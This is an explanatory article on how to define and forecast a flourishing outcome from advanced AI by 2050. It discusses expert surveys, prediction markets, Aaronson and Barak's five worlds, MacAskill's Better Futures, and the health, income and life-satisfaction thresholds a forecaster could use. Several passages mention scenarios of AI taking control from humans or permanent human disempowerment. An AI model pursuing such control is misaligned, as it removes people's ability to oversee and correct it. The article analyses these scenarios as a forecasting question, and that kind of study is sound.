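# Forecasting a flourishing outcome from advanced AI by 2050: what would count and how likely it is

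## What the forecast is about

A forecast of a flourishing outcome from advanced AI by 2050 is an estimate of how likely AI is to make people's health, material welfare and lives as a whole far better by then than they are today. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most work. The forecast depends on two better-known questions, when such AI will arrive and whether it will cause a catastrophe. Answering them isn't enough, because the world could get advanced AI and avoid catastrophe while most people still live much as they do now.

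AI researchers have answered versions of this question in surveys for more than a decade. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016; short version 2014), Müller and Bostrom polled experts on when machines would reach a high level of intelligence and whether this would be good or bad for humanity. The research group AI Impacts ran larger surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents assumed that machines would at some point outdo human workers at everything, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a separate 2019 survey that included the same question.

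None of these researchers had to name a year for the good or bad effects. A question on Metaculus, a forecasting website where members of the public post probabilities, does set a date. *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) opened on 22 January 2024 and is due to resolve on 1 January 2050. The worlds come from *Five Worlds of AI*, a blog post by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak. It describes two worlds in which AI does great good (one is called an "AI utopia"), two in which it does great harm, and one in which progress in AI stalls.

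The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, members of the US public and superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments). Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, it asked the panel about AI's possible benefits one at a time: deaths from three infectious diseases, US life expectancy, economic growth, the value that users place on AI, and how people rate their own lives. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results, and its title summarizes them fairly.

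### The basic terms

Forecasters who disagree about advanced AI often have different machines in mind. Grace and colleagues used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and they told respondents to think of feasibility, not adoption. This standard is very demanding, because a single ordinary task that machines still do worse than people, such as wiring a new house, rules out HLMI. But it is lax about use, since HLMI can exist while hardly anybody uses it.

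Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more familiar term than HLMI, but it has no agreed definition. OpenAI has described AGI in one line as "a system that can solve human-level problems", which could arguably describe products already on sale. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the facts and still give dates for AGI and HLMI that are decades apart. Small changes of wording have a similar effect. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the year by which respondents collectively gave a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116.

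Outcome categories are the possible outcomes among which a forecaster divides 100%, so giving more to a very good future means giving less to another outcome. This works only if the categories do not overlap and together cover every possibility. Aaronson and Barak did not claim that their five worlds meet these conditions. They wrote that humanity might end up in a mixture of the worlds or in none of them, or might move from one to another over time, and they declined to attach probabilities. Metaculus users have still had to divide 100% among the five.

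Resolution criteria are the written rules for judging whether a forecasting question turned out true or false. A rule that refers to a published death rate leaves little to argue about. The criteria are weaker for Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, a market on the same five worlds at another forecasting site, which will resolve in 2150 according to the opinions of the site's moderators. Traders must therefore forecast the opinions of moderators who have not been born yet, as well as the state of the world. According to the market's description, 2150 and 2050 are both too distant for bettors who want a profit, which removes one of the usual reasons for taking market prices seriously.

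A conditional forecast is a probability or a value that assumes something else happens first. For instance, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave separate figures for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Such a figure doesn't measure how likely the condition is. Conditions are also easy to overlook. Even the HLMI date of 2047 is conditional, because respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so it doesn't account for wars and collapses that would delay HLMI.

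A base rate is how often something of the same kind has happened before. For example, US life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, or roughly four years per quarter-century. A rise of ten years between now and 2050 would require about two and a half times that pace. Such a rise is possible, but a forecaster who expects it should explain what will be different.

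### Three forms of the question

People who ask "how likely is a flourishing outcome?" may mean any of three questions. The conditional question is how likely a flourishing outcome is, at any time, if advanced AI arrives. The dated question is how likely it is by 2050 for any reason, whether or not advanced AI arrives. The causal question is how likely AI is to bring about a flourishing outcome by 2050 that would not have happened without it.

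The answers can differ a lot even for one person with consistent beliefs. In an invented example, a forecaster thinks that advanced AI has a 60% chance of arriving before 2050 and that, if it ever arrives, there is a 30% chance a flourishing outcome eventually follows. Many of those outcomes would come after 2050, so she sees only a 15% chance of a flourishing outcome by 2050 if advanced AI arrives before then. She sees a 1% chance that ordinary progress will produce one by 2050 without advanced AI.

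| Form | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: at any time, if advanced AI arrives | her direct judgement | 30% |
| Dated: by 2050, for whatever reason | 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 1% | 9.4% |
| Causal: by 2050, because of AI | 0.6 × (15% − 1%) | 8.4% |

The dated answer is one percentage point higher than the causal answer because it includes the chance that ordinary progress would have sufficed anyway. (Subtracting that chance to get the causal answer assumes that AI does not spoil any future that ordinary progress would have made good.) The gap is small here because the bar is high. If the bar were low enough that the chance of clearing it was 40% with ordinary progress alone and 50% with advanced AI, the dated answer would rise to 46% and the causal answer would fall to 6%. A forecaster can thus get an impressive figure for 2050 by choosing a target that the world was quite likely to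 reach without AI.

The existing exercises use different forms of the question. Grace and colleagues used the conditional form: respondents assumed that HLMI existed and judged its effect "in the long run". Reading their answers as odds for 2050 ignores both the chance that HLMI does not arrive in time and the years its benefits would need to spread. If HLMI became feasible in 2047, only three years would remain. The Metaculus question has a date and includes AI's role in its description of each world, but users do not have to judge what would have happened without AI. The summer 2026 panel is closer to the causal form because readers can compare its figures for rapid and slow progress. But the slow scenario also includes AI, so the difference measures the effect of faster AI progress, not of AI itself.

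A forecast of a flourishing outcome from advanced AI by 2050 is about how likely AI is to cause that outcome by then. A forecaster can't take this forecast directly from any of these sources and has to build it from parts.

### When a gain counts

A gain is materially realised when it has happened by the stated date and shows in measures of people's lives. Suppose that in 2045 a laboratory finds a compound that cures a common cancer. By 2050 the death rate from that cancer may have hardly moved, because the drug must first pass trials in patients, win approval from regulators, go into production, and sell at a price that someone can pay. Clinics must also diagnose the disease early enough, and doctors must prescribe the drug. The gain would be materially realised only if the death rate had fallen by 2050, however certain the drug's eventual benefit.

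The delay between discovery and benefit can last for generations. Drugs to cure tuberculosis and malaria and to control HIV have existed for decades, yet the three diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Many members of its panel blamed inadequate health systems and poverty, and doubted that treatments discovered by AI would be a key factor in reducing these deaths in the near term. Several others thought AI might instead lower the toll by reducing poverty. Whole technologies can also stall after discovery. Aaronson and Barak cite nuclear power, whose early promise remains mostly unrealised, many would argue more for political and social reasons than technical ones.

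A forecast for 2050 should count only benefits that have arrived by then, because crediting promised ones requires a second forecast about what happens after 2050, which nobody could check in 2050. This rule is strict. A world with a dozen proven cures on their way to patients would be in a much better position than today's, but a forecaster who counts only lower death rates would score it as a failure. That objection has some force when judging whether AI was worth having, but less when scoring a forecast with a date. The definition of HLMI stresses feasibility, so it covers what can be done in the laboratory and not whether the benefits have reached people.

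### AI at the end of 2026

AI systems now do some expert work that researchers recently expected to be decades away. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The communities behind the proof-checking language Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof, which runs to 17 million lines of code, a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Respondents to the 2023 survey had expected AI to need about 27 years for a problem of this rank. The comparison is not quite fair to them because Alpöge steered the work, although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).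 The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists flagship releases from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of that month. OpenAI's, GPT-6.2 Astra, is the first model it has released to the public that it rates High for the ability to help improve AI systems (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*, 2026). By late November, an active business user was sending 3.5 times as many weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable models as in April, according to the company's *The demand for frontier intelligence*. These proofs, ratings and request counts are evidence of what AI can do and that people use it, but evidence of a materially realised gain would have to come from mortality, incomes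 and how people rate their lives.

### The forecaster's steps

The order of work matters, because a forecaster who starts with a number tends to find a definition that fits it.

1. Define the outcome. The forecaster writes down what has to be true in 2050, for whom, and who will judge it, in terms that an optimist and a pessimist would apply in the same way.
2. Choose measures and set a threshold for each, that is, the value it must reach for the outcome to count. The threshold has to lie well above the baseline, the value that the measure would reach by 2050 without advanced AI, or the forecast will credit AI with ordinary progress.
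3. Find base rates: how often health, income or life satisfaction has improved by that much in that many years, and what was going on at the time.
4. Read existing forecasts, and note for each one what it means by AI, which of the three forms it answers and what it takes for granted. It helps to do this after looking at the base rates, since other people's figures are hard to forget.
5. Estimate each link in the chain from AI to better lives. Advanced AI has to arrive early enough, raise output and speed up science, and do so without a catastrophe; the gains then have to reach most people. Each estimate assumes that the earlier links have held.
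6. Combine the links by multiplying them, and compare the product with the base rates and with the forecasts of others. Long chains shrink fast: five links at 80% each leave 33%. If the product looks far too low or too high, the forecaster goes back to find the link responsible, and leaves the definition alone.

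## Defining the outcome so that it can be judged

Most wordings in current surveys and markets are too loose for an optimist and a pessimist to apply in the same way. A forecaster has to make the choices that these wordings leave open.

### The wording in the largest survey

Grace and colleagues asked about the overall impact of HLMI on humanity "in the long run", and the best of their five outcome categories was "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)". This category has no date, so events by any given year could not prove a respondent wrong. It also has no measure, and no threshold separates it from the next category, "on balance good". Its example mentions only how fast flourishing grows, so a quick recovery from a terrible war would arguably count. To judge an "impact", respondents also had to compare the future with a world that never built HLMI, which each of them had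 to imagine independently.

The worst category, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", is better defined because extinction is a definite event. Grace and colleagues also asked separate questions, in three wordings, about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The answers were close to those for "extremely bad", so the researchers suggest that respondents mostly had such disasters in mind. They report no similar check at the good end, where respondents may have pictured outcomes as different as good hospitals everywhere and a galaxy full of happy minds.

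Researchers have defined disaster more precisely than flourishing. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction before 2050, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss between 2025 and 2030. Someone judging a forecast could apply these thresholds, although treating them as equally bad values a life at only $100,000.

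### Five worlds and a scale of impact

Aaronson and Barak's five worlds look more concrete than the survey's categories. The option labels on Manifold distinguish four of them by whether AI does good or harm and whether our civilization "recognizably continues". In the fifth, AI-Fizzle, AI never has a huge impact.

| | Civilization recognizably continues | Civilization changes beyond recognition |
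|---|---|---|
| AI does great good | Futurama | Singularia |
| AI does great harm | AI-Dystopia | Paperclipalypse |

In Futurama, as Aaronson and Barak describe it, AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one. It does much of the work of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, but people use it as a tool and hardly anyone thinks it is sentient. AI also helps reduce poverty and gives more people access to food, health care and education. In Singularia, AIs improve themselves without human data or hardware, pursue their own goals and act toward humans "like benevolent gods", providing unlimited abundance. The two worlds differ in how far AI takes over, but a flourishing outcome could occur in either, because people's lives could become far better whether humans or AIs are in charge.

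The combined probability of Futurama and Singularia is not the chance of a flourishing outcome, because Futurama requires only a large positive impact on the whole. The information revolution is one of the comparisons given for that impact, and a world that gained about as much from AI as it has from computers might not be far better than today's.

The borders between the worlds are also unclear. Aaronson and Barak concede that some people could call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where the world of cyborgs was, Aaronson replied that it probably belonged to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards a cyborg's life as heaven, hell or neither. A trader on Manifold asked what happens if there are several gods and only some are benevolent. Another asked whether AI-Fizzle covers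 a future in which a world war ends AI research. The market's rules don't cover either case. A critic in *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, said the trouble arises because each name covers a group of futures with similar outcomes, but the description fits one typical member. Judges will therefore have the most trouble with untypical futures.

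The problem remains if somebody's opinion decides the outcome. Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* is an older market on the same worlds. Its creator calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use the market's own probabilities as a guide to resolving it. Traders who push up the price of Singularia would then make Singularia more likely to win, unless the creator notices and overrules them. The Forecasting Research Institute made a related mistake. It asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed the rapid scenario, and first reported the answer as if it were the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers objected in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

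Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale measures how much a technology changes the world, but not whether the change is welcome. Silver, a statistician and forecaster, introduced it in his book *On the Edge*, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the definitions in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Like the earthquake scale, it is logarithmic, and higher readings are rarer. Post-it notes are a 6, credit cards a low 7, and electricity and the internet an 8. The scale ignores whether a change is welcome, so nuclear weapons rank as a 9 alongside fire and the printing press. AI taking control of the planet from humans would be a 10. Silver used a separate chart for good and bad outcomes at each level, and Mowshowitz agrees with him that a 10 would be either very good or very bad.

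Forecasts of size are therefore easy to misread as forecasts of benefit. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median LEAP expert expects that by 2040 AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century", which is also Silver's phrase for level 8. An expert could expect AI to reach that level and, without contradiction, expect most people to be worse off.

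### The choices a definition has to settle

A forecast of flourishing should cover the whole world by default, because one limited to rich countries would leave out most of humanity. A separate figure for the richest countries is still worth reporting. They tend to keep the best records, and gains from AI may well show there first. They also offer a cleaner test of new technology, because a poor country can raise life expectancy with existing medicines, while a country that already uses them needs something new. A large gap between the global and rich-country figures would also show that the gains were not spreading.

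Average income can rise even when most people gain nothing. Imagine a world of ten people in which one earns 60 and the other nine earn 10 each. If the rich person's income triples, average income rises by 80%, from 15 to 27, but the other nine gain nothing. AI-Dystopia, with its mass unemployment and tiny rich elite, might look like this, and a judge who checked only average income could mistake it for Futurama. Requiring gains for the very worst-off avoids that mistake, but then a civil war in one small country would make the whole world fail the test. A workable rule would be based on how the person in the middle fares, with a minimum for the poorest group.

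The definition has to refer to the level reached rather than the speed of change, because only materially realised gains count. Speed does show a transformation earlier. If AI began to raise world income by 20% a year at the start of 2048, the world would be only 44% richer two years later, even though an extraordinary change was under way.

Comparing 2050 with today is easy because anyone can look up today's figures. The baseline is a fairer comparison, but nobody can observe it. A forecaster can get most of the advantages of both by setting a numerical threshold well above an existing projection and writing that threshold into the question, so that the judge needs only the observed value.

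Averaging the results for 2048 to 2050 is more reliable than using 2050 alone, because a pandemic that year could make a world that had flourished for a decade fail the test, and an unusual boom could make a poor one pass. People who want proof that flourishing lasts would need either a later resolution date or an earlier start. For example, twenty good years by the end of 2050 would have to begin in 2031.

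The hardest choice is whether to require that AI caused the outcome. By 2050 AI may be used in almost every laboratory, office and clinic, as electricity is now, and few gains will be due to it alone. Suppose AI finds a malaria vaccine in 2035 that human researchers would have found in 2041. The lives saved in those six years would be due to AI, but by 2050 the death rate may be about what it would have been without it. Indirect effects are even harder to trace. If AI makes a country rich enough to build clinics, and the clinics hand out drugs from the 1990s, looking at how the drugs were developed won't reveal AI's contribution.

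Judges could decide whether AI caused the outcome, but forecasters would then be predicting the judges' opinions about what would have happened without AI. It is better to leave the cause out of the question and let forecasters account for it in their own calculations. If the bar is high, the probability of meeting it by 2050 is only slightly above the probability that AI causes it to be met. That small difference is acceptable because a judge can settle the question from published figures. The method can also err in the other direction, since a war could keep the world below the bar and make the answer no even if AI did a great deal of good.

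Figures for health, income and satisfaction don't measure who holds power, or whether humans hold it at all, which they don't in Singularia. The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, published the strategic scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), *Plan A* warns that even if developers align AI with human values, one person or a handful of people could end up in effective control of the world's only army of superintelligent machines. Such rulers might still keep everyone healthy and rich.

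The definitions conflict over whether a world in which humans permanently lose control can be a good outcome. Svenska Dagbladet's wording treats such a loss as comparable to extinction, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) stresses that the extinction question in AI Impacts' latest survey also covers lasting, severe disempowerment. Yet Aaronson and Barak call rule by benevolent machines an "AI utopia". The same world could therefore be classed as extremely good in one exercise and as a catastrophe in another, and a forecaster who took probabilities from both would count it twice.

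Building human control and political freedom into the definition would remove the overlap, and many people care about both. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, and 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. The objections to including them in the definition are mainly practical. Ratings of freedom depend more on expert judgement than figures for deaths and incomes do, and much of the world lacks political freedom today for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. A separate yes-or-no question about control preserves the information without making the main question harder to settle.

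Whether to count the welfare of non-human minds could matter more than any other choice in the definition. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) and his co-author on some of the essays, Fin Moorhouse, think the suffering of the tens of billions of farmed animals that live in misery every year may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. If they are right, people's lives could become far better while the world as a whole became worse. Digital minds, if they come to exist, might greatly outnumber people, and society could go wrong either by owning them like software or by giving them votes and losing control. Isaac Grosof, commenting on the five worlds, would call a future Singularia if beings of any kind led joyous lives in it. But researchers have no agreed test for whether an AI system feels anything,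 so a judge in 2050 may be unable to apply a criterion that includes digital minds. The definition of flourishing used here covers only people, which is a real limitation.

### How good is good enough

MacAskill and Moorhouse also raise the broader concern that a future of health, wealth and freedom might still be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. They give extinction a value of 0 and a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. Any other future has value *p* if getting it for certain would be exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. They call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great" and one worth more than 0.9 a "eutopia".

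Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live as they like, without war or environmental ruin and with little suffering among animals or digital minds. On a view they call "easygoing liberalism", abundance and freedom are basically enough, so this world is at least mostly great. They think that view is probably wrong, because a single unnoticed mistake could lose most of the possible value. People might stay in one solar system when they could have filled galaxies with good lives. Or they might create vast numbers of blissful minds without knowledge or friendship, which would be ideal if only pleasant experience matters but an enormous waste if other things matter too.

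A toy model by MacAskill and Moorhouse shows how one flaw can greatly reduce the value of the future. In the model, that value is the product of several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, about 7% of the value at the 99.9th percentile, which is 0.48.

They then look for moral views that would make a mostly great future easy to reach, and find few. If value grows in proportion to resources, even an ideal society across the whole Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible total, because roughly 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value has a low ceiling, size matters less, but someone who adds up goods and bads separately may then have to reject a future because one part in 10²² of its resources goes to something bad. The remaining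 option, subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling, is more forgiving. Strangely, though, it implies that a tiny shift in a vast civilization's balance of goods and bads can change it from being as bad as extinction to being a eutopia.

The review *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures worse than extinction, because factors between 0 and 1 can never multiply to a negative number. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society that gets one big thing right may be likelier to get the next one right, and if the five factors moved together perfectly, the average value would be 1/6, more than five times the average under independence. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse concedes that the framing has a "missing mood", because a future worth a tiny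 fraction of the best one sounds barren, but our own world with all the harm and pain removed might score that low.

The essays contain a good argument for the opposing view, that large gains in health and income are enough for a practical definition. Philosophers disagree about whether wellbeing consists in pleasant experience, in goods such as knowledge and friendship, or in getting what one wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that these theories now have fairly similar practical implications, because money, education and health usually improve wellbeing on all of them. They expect the implications to diverge in a very advanced civilization that can design new kinds of beings. If most people in 2050 are still ordinary humans, supporters of rival theories should be able to agree that lives have improved, whatever they think of the distant future. But some people with religious or conservative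 outlooks may not agree, because they see growing wealth as a threat to good ways of living.

The two sides also use different standards. A flourishing outcome has to be far better than today, while a eutopia has to be close to the best possible. If the best possible future spans 20 billion galaxies, every conceivable 2050 would achieve almost none of its value, so a dated forecast should use the comparison with today. The essays also give a good reason to ask about control. MacAskill's priority is "viatopia", a state in which the risk of ruin is very low, many moral views can thrive and society can still steer towards better outcomes. A healthy, rich world under a permanent dictatorship would not meet that definition.

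Because of this dispute, some of the spread in the survey answers may come from the researchers' values. Two researchers who expect the same events will give "extremely good" very different probabilities if one is easygoing and the other shares MacAskill's standards.

### A vague category, rewritten

Applied to Grace and colleagues' best category, these choices lead to a question like the following, with the thresholds still to be filled in:

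> On average over 2048, 2049 and 2050, will the world meet the stated thresholds for health, the median person's material welfare and how people rate their own lives, and will the poorest fifth of people be better off than in 2025 on all three measures? The judge will use the first edition of each named data set that covers 2050.

| Original wording | Replacement | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
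| "in the long run" | average of 2048 to 2050 | sets a date and evens out a freak year |
| "rapid growth" | levels | counts only gains that have arrived |
| "human flourishing" | three measures, each with its own threshold | gives the judge something to look up |
| impact "on humanity" | the whole world, with a condition for the poorest fifth | stops a rich minority from carrying the result |
| impact of HLMI, assuming it exists | no mention of AI | spares the judge a ruling on causes |
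| no source | named data sets and editions | prevents a dispute over later revisions |

The world has to meet each threshold separately because an average of the three could hide a disaster in one of them. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.02. A forecaster can agree that long lives and high incomes don't make up for a miserable population without accepting the whole theory that such factors multiply.

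Forecasts of AI capability routinely name their data source. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more, as measured on a benchmark run by the research group METR. But published figures can be revised. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the result for one computer-use benchmark changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, which would reverse the answer to a question with a threshold of 70%. Estimates of world income and mortality can also be revised, so a question that uses them has to specify which edition counts.

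The original question was conditional, while the rewritten one sets a date, which may itself affect the answer. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely HLMI was by certain years, and asked others by what year it would reach certain probabilities. The first group put the 50% point 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away, although the event was the same. Forecasters who answer the rewritten question could check their answer by also naming the year by which they would put the chance at 50%.

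A second question, about control, is whether people in general can still change in 2050 who or what holds final power over their societies. A panel would have to judge this, with its members and voting rule fixed in advance, and its verdict would be less reliable than a mortality table. Together, the two questions sort every outcome into exactly one of four categories: thresholds met with human control, met without it, missed with it, and missed without it. A good Futurama belongs in the first category and Singularia in the second. Extinction belongs in the last, along with a poor world under machine rule. Someone who thinks flourishing requires human control can use the probability of the first category alone, and someone who cares only about how people live can add the probabilities of the first two.

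## Choosing measures and setting thresholds

The rewritten question still needs numbers. A forecaster can supply them only for measures that have a baseline and that someone is likely to be publishing in 2050, so long-running series are the safest choice. Mahler and Wadhwa (2026), in *Global Progress*, a World Bank data story, found only a handful of development indicators with data back to 1950, including life expectancy, schooling, poverty and electricity supply.

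Official projections mostly extend past trends, so they can stand in for a world without advanced AI, but the results depend on which trend is extended. Mahler and Wadhwa estimate that 150 million fewer people would be extremely poor today if progress had not slowed in the last decade. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) extends the trend of 2000 to 2013 instead and gets 243 million fewer. A forecaster who thinks the slowdown is temporary will expect less poverty without advanced AI, and so will credit AI with less of any later gain.

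### Health

Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years that newborns would live if today's death rates at each age never changed. It reflects deaths from every cause, and one bad year can change it a lot. The world figure fell to 70.9 years during the Covid-19 pandemic and was back at 73.3 in 2024, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024), a copy of a United Nations press release. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) gives 73.8 for 2026, from the same projections. The United Nations still lists the 2024 edition as its latest, so even the 2026 figure is a projection.

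The United Nations projects a global life expectancy of 77.4 years in 2054, according to Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024), and linear interpolation from 2024 gives about 77 for 2050. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which coordinates the Global Burden of Disease study, forecasts 78.1 years for 2050, according to loveMONEY's *Where people are predicted to live the longest by 2050*. A sensible baseline is therefore 77 to 78. Either figure hides wide regional gaps, since a child born in 2026 can expect to live 64.4 years in Africa and 79.6 in Europe, according to *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED.

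Life expectancy doesn't account for illness. Healthy life expectancy, which the World Health Organization (WHO) defines as the years a person can expect to live in full health, is about 62 years worldwide, according to the statistics site GeoRank. The average person thus spends more than a decade in less than full health. The Statesman's *Global life expectancy, poor health to rise by 2050* covers a forecast in which men gain 4.9 years of life and women 4.2, though its title suggests that some of those years would be spent in poor health. IHME's own series for healthy life expectancy starts higher than the WHO's, at about 65 years in 2022, and reaches only about 67 in 2050. Healthy life expectancy is closer to what people want than life expectancy is, but it makes a poor threshold because statisticians have to decide how much health a person loses to conditions such as deafness or back pain,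 and revising those weights could change the result.

Child mortality shows whether basic care reaches poor families. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) notes that low-cost, proven interventions could have prevented most of the 4.9 million deaths before age five in 2024. The figures in Scoop's copy imply roughly 134 million births a year, which puts the rate at about 37 deaths per 1,000 births. The rate fell by 3.9% a year from 2000 to 2015 and by only 1.5% a year since, according to UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026). It would be about 25 in 2050 at the slower pace and about 13 at the faster one. The measure leaves out everyone over five, so a forecaster can't use it alone.

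### Incomes and poverty

GDP per person is the value of everything an economy produces in a year divided by its population. The World Bank's figure for the world in 2024 is roughly $14,000. GDP per person measures the capacity to make people better off but does not show who receives the goods. AI may make it a worse guide to how well off people are. A boom in building data centres raises GDP before it raises anyone's consumption, and free medical advice from a chatbot may lower GDP by replacing a paid visit to a doctor.

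As a baseline, the World Bank projects that the world economy will grow by 2.5% in 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and a post on its blog gives the same projected average for the 2020s. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) puts population growth at 0.83% this year and projects 0.5% in 2046. Economic growth of 2.5% a year would therefore leave between 1.7% and 2% per person, which would make the average person about 1.5 times as rich by 2050.

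Median consumption, the amount the person in the middle of the world's distribution lives on each day, is much harder for a few rich people to distort. The World Bank's poverty report counts 811 million people living on less than $3.00 a day in 2026, about 10% of humanity, and 3.7 billion on less than $8.30, about 45%. These are 2021 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. If incomes follow the usual skewed curve, called log-normal, these shares imply that the person in the middle lives on about $9.40 and the person a fifth of the way up on about $4.50. Growth at the baseline rate would bring the median to about $14 by 2050. The median still leaves out public services such as free schools, and the household surveys behind it record income in some countries and consumption in others.

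The $3.00 line marks extreme poverty. In *Extreme Poverty*, Mahler (2026) calculates that if countries stay on their current paths, the share of people below the line will rise from about 10% to about 15% by 2050, an increase of more than 600 million people. The main reason is that the population is growing by nearly 2.5% a year in countries where over a tenth of people are extremely poor, against 0.5% elsewhere, so the world's poverty rate can rise even while every country's rate falls.

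Official forecasters disagree about whether extreme poverty will rise or fall over the next four years. The United Nations' *No poverty* projects a rate of about 9% for 2030, leaving aside the recent crisis in the Middle East. The World Bank's report, which assumes that each country grows as it did from 2010 to 2019, projects that both the rate and the number of people in extreme poverty will be higher in 2030 than today. Anyone who sets a poverty threshold therefore has to name the projection it is meant to beat. Mahler calls the extreme poverty line austere, so rising above it is not the same as having a decent life.

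### Working hours and life satisfaction

Working hours are the obvious measure of leisure, and many people hope AI will let them work less. According to the OECD, workers in its mostly rich member countries average a little over 1,700 hours a year. There is no standard projection to 2050. The larger problem is that hours fall both when people choose a four-day week and when employers stop hiring them. Averages per worker also leave out anyone who has lost a job altogether, so half a country's workers could lose their jobs without changing the figure. Hours are worth reporting alongside incomes, but they are not a sound basis for a threshold.

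The Cantril ladder measures how people rate their own lives. Gallup's interviewers ask respondents to picture a ladder, with the best possible life for them at 10 and the worst at 0, and to say where they stand. More than 100,000 people in about 130 countries answer in a typical year, according to Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction*, and the published scores are three-year averages. The world average was 5.44 in 2025.

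The ladder captures things that economic measures leave out, such as loneliness or fear of a neighbour. But people judge their lives against what they think possible, and that can change. If AI cured ageing for the rich, everyone else might put the top rung higher and themselves lower, even though their lives were no worse. The baseline is nearly flat. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the average score has barely moved in over a decade, and its panel's median forecasts for 2040 are only about 5.5 to 5.6.

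### What growth does in 24 years

If income per person grows at a steady annual rate *g*, income in 2050 will be (1 + *g*)²⁴ times income in 2026. Small differences in the growth rate therefore lead to large differences in income by 2050, but the date when faster growth begins matters as much. The table assumes that income per person grows 2% a year until that date.

| Growth rate | Begins in 2026 | Begins in 2033 | Begins in 2040 |
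|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 5% | 3.2 times | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 9.8 times | 5.8 times | 3.4 times |

Ten years of 10% growth, which would surprise most economists if the whole world achieved it, raise income less than 24 years of 5% growth. Forecasters should therefore start from the income level they set as a threshold and work out the growth needed to reach it. Tripling income by 2050 takes 4.7% a year from now on, and a forecaster who expects AI to have little effect on output before 2035 has to expect closer to 7% a year after that.

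### Composite measures

A composite combines several measures into one number, which makes it attractive as a threshold. The best known is the Human Development Index (HDI) of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). It is the geometric mean of three scores between 0 and 1, that is, the cube root of their product:

health = (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20)

education = average of (expected years of schooling / 18) and (adults' mean years of schooling / 15)

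income = ln(national income per person / 100) / ln(75,000 / 100)

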